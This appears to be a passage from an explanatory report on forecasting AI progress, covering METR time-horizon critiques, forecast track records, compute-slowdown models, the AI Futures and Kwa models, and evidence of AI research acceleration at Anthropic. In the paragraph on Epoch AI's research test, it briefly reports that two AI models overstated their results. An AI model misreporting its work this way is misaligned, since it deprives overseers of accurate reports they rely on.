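The logistic formula assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the easier range, so some of the growth between 2023 and early 2025 required little improvement. Models released since then have had to improve more for each doubling, which makes the recent acceleration more impressive. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

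The human times are also uncertain. METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. One untested bias is that METR's stronger professionals may have done the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

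For most of 2026, METR also had too few long tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 40 hours, although the longest task in the set took only 30. Another critique, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that recent horizons depended on just 14 tasks, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning. AI companies train their models on similar problems, so one or two extra successes could raise the horizon a lot without the model getting better at other work.

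A more radical criticism is that the growth was never exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models and found that its steepest point was on 6 June 2025. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. The best models around that date had horizons of roughly an hour and a half to two hours, so the ceiling would be under four hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026. Eleven days later METR added an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and the lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling.

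They had minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives the few newest models almost all the influence over the curve. They said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their other model multiplies two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning, and puts the steepest point of the reasoning curve in June 2026. METR's November figures show no sign of a slowdown so far. They could still be right that the growth has come from a series of separate advances, like the envelope curve of vehicle speeds, and would stop without a new one.

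### How the forecasts did

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20. Cotra allowed for faster recent growth and guessed 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below 40. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and raised the guess to over 100 hours. By November the first guess was clearly too low and the second looked too high.

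In a broader test, Epoch AI and two partner organisations scored 421 people on their predictions of AI results in 2025. Most of them worked in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| End of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
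| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, though o3's announced results had already raised the FrontierMath record to 24%, which may have helped them. They were worse at predicting the effects of AI progress. Revenue was almost double their forecast, although few people were more optimistic about AI than they were, and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted.

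In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, were furthest off. AI experts came closer but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts were also too low, including a prediction that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

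These results support extrapolating steep trends over a year or two. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts of automated research, because research has not been automated yet.

### If computing power grows more slowly

The time horizon grew while companies were rapidly increasing their computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to the horizon if that increase slowed. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute. Then

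growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where each growth is a yearly percentage rate and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that the number of experiments depends on computing power. After a while this gives

growth of algorithmic efficiency = k × growth of compute for experiments

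where k is smaller if new ideas get harder to find quickly. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, and substituting the second equation into the first gives

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + k) × growth of compute

The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ, the ratio of the horizon's growth rate to compute's, must have been constant. With γ constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

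They checked whether γ was constant using two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of different sizes trained by the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose almost linearly with training compute, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They considered this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

OpenAI projects that its compute will grow quickly until about 2028 and more slowly after that. With this slowdown, AI would reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% horizon of one month would come seven years later than under the simple trend, because more of the growth in horizon length would happen during the slowdown.

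The size of these delays depends on when growth slows. At the November 2026 rate, AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins, so only longer horizons would be much delayed. The delays also rest on the assumption that the supply of researchers, human or artificial, does not affect algorithmic progress. If AI systems can speed up research without more computing power, the proportionality does not hold.

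### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published a model in December 2025 that allows for that feedback. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One input to the model is the effective compute needed to reach this milestone. The forecasters initially estimated this by guessing the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then converting it to effective compute using the past relationship between the two.

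Kokotajlo guessed that the threshold was an 80% horizon of three years of work, then lowered it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, this change brings the date forward by only six months. A 50% horizon of one working week suggests an 80% horizon of about one working day. Reaching one year from there would take about eight doublings, which gives a date of spring 2029.

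The date is far more sensitive to whether each doubling takes less time than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing the parameter for this can move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. There is a good reason to expect doublings to speed up. Cotra points out that debugging one fault is hard to divide between people, while a month-long project usually splits into smaller jobs. If every long project did, an AI that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people do better when they see the whole project than when they see only their own part. If it did, no particular horizon would mark the arrival of an Automated Coder.

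In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways of setting the threshold. Its members prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2 and expected uplift minus one to double every five months until uplift reached about 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. The uplift threshold is easier to estimate than a time-horizon threshold, but current uplift is harder to measure. Anthropic's staff reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part.

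The other method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and used the same model. They acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs.

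### A simpler model

Kwa's model has 8 parameters against 33 in the AI Futures Model and does not use time horizons at all. It tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As effective compute grows, f follows a logistic curve that approaches 100% but never gets there. Humans do the remaining tasks, so the effective supply of labour is L/(1 − f), where L is the number of researchers. Automating half the tasks doubles it. Research output is then

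R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where C is computing power, and α and ζ (zeta) measure how much labour and compute contribute.

Kwa guessed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026, and assumed that going from 50% to 73% would take 4 to 67 times as much effective compute. With these inputs, the median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. Kwa chose conservative assumptions on purpose and thought that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

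The simpler model makes it easier to see that the predicted date depends mainly on how quickly extra compute turns into automation and how fast new algorithms get harder to find. But a hindcast cannot validate it, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Its inputs are also mostly educated guesses, as in the larger model.

### Research judgment as a missing factor

Companies improve models at coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer immediately. But it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Research judgment could therefore be a missing factor that METR's original tasks, which were scored automatically, would not have detected.

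The November update included tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models did no better than chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

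Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) comes closer to real research. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but had already been exposed to the method.

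Some evidence points the other way. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research judgment, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

Weak judgment doesn't fully explain the gap between benchmarks and real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Writing that code is ordinary engineering, so something other than weak judgment must be holding the agents back. They may lack an employee's knowledge of a large, messy system.

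OpenAI's agents have a 50% horizon of only a few hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons and found that those inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may arise because researchers give the agents tasks that nobody could complete. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

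Real-work and benchmark horizons may differ less in growth rate than in length. If the odds of success fall with task length as steeply as in METR's 2025 results, a rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% in seven months means that the horizon grew about 3.4-fold, doubling every four months. That is nearly METR's rate, from a much lower starting point. Naam disagrees, and finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmarks from June to October. If the real-work horizon is ten times shorter but grows at METR's rate, it is only about a year behind. If it grows more slowly, the gap will keep widening.

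### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI can already speed up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let METR's researchers interview staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

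The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). One objection is that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and the rate otherwise didn't change. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue the faster trend.

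Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A benchmark index measures the checkable skills at which models are strongest, so it may overstate how much research as a whole has sped up.

A smaller experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured a speed-up directly. People had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, again on a task with a checkable result.

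Doubling progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output, because progress also depends on computing power. In Kwa's model, with α at 0.25, raising research output 1.7-fold takes 1.7⁴, or about 8.4, times as much effective labour, so AI would have to do 88% of the tasks. The middle of Kwa's input ranges puts that share at a little over half by November 2026. Either AI already does most of the research work at Anthropic, or labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

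The estimate also surprised the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the estimate implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of such an acceleration below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. In August they had judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario (Kokotajlo and others, 2025). By November, the estimated acceleration was five months ahead of that scenario.

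In response, they moved their forecasts much earlier. Their next milestone after the Automated Coder is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
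| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The change in November was larger than the table suggests, because the later milestone is harder. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the full model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

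This update relies heavily on one estimate, which has a wide range and rests mostly on secret evidence. If the acceleration were only 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, there would have been little for their model to explain. In Kwa's equation, weak research judgment would limit the speed-up but not prevent it. If AI did nine-tenths of the work, the labour supply would grow at most tenfold. With α at 0.25, that would raise research output only 1.8-fold unless computing power grew too.
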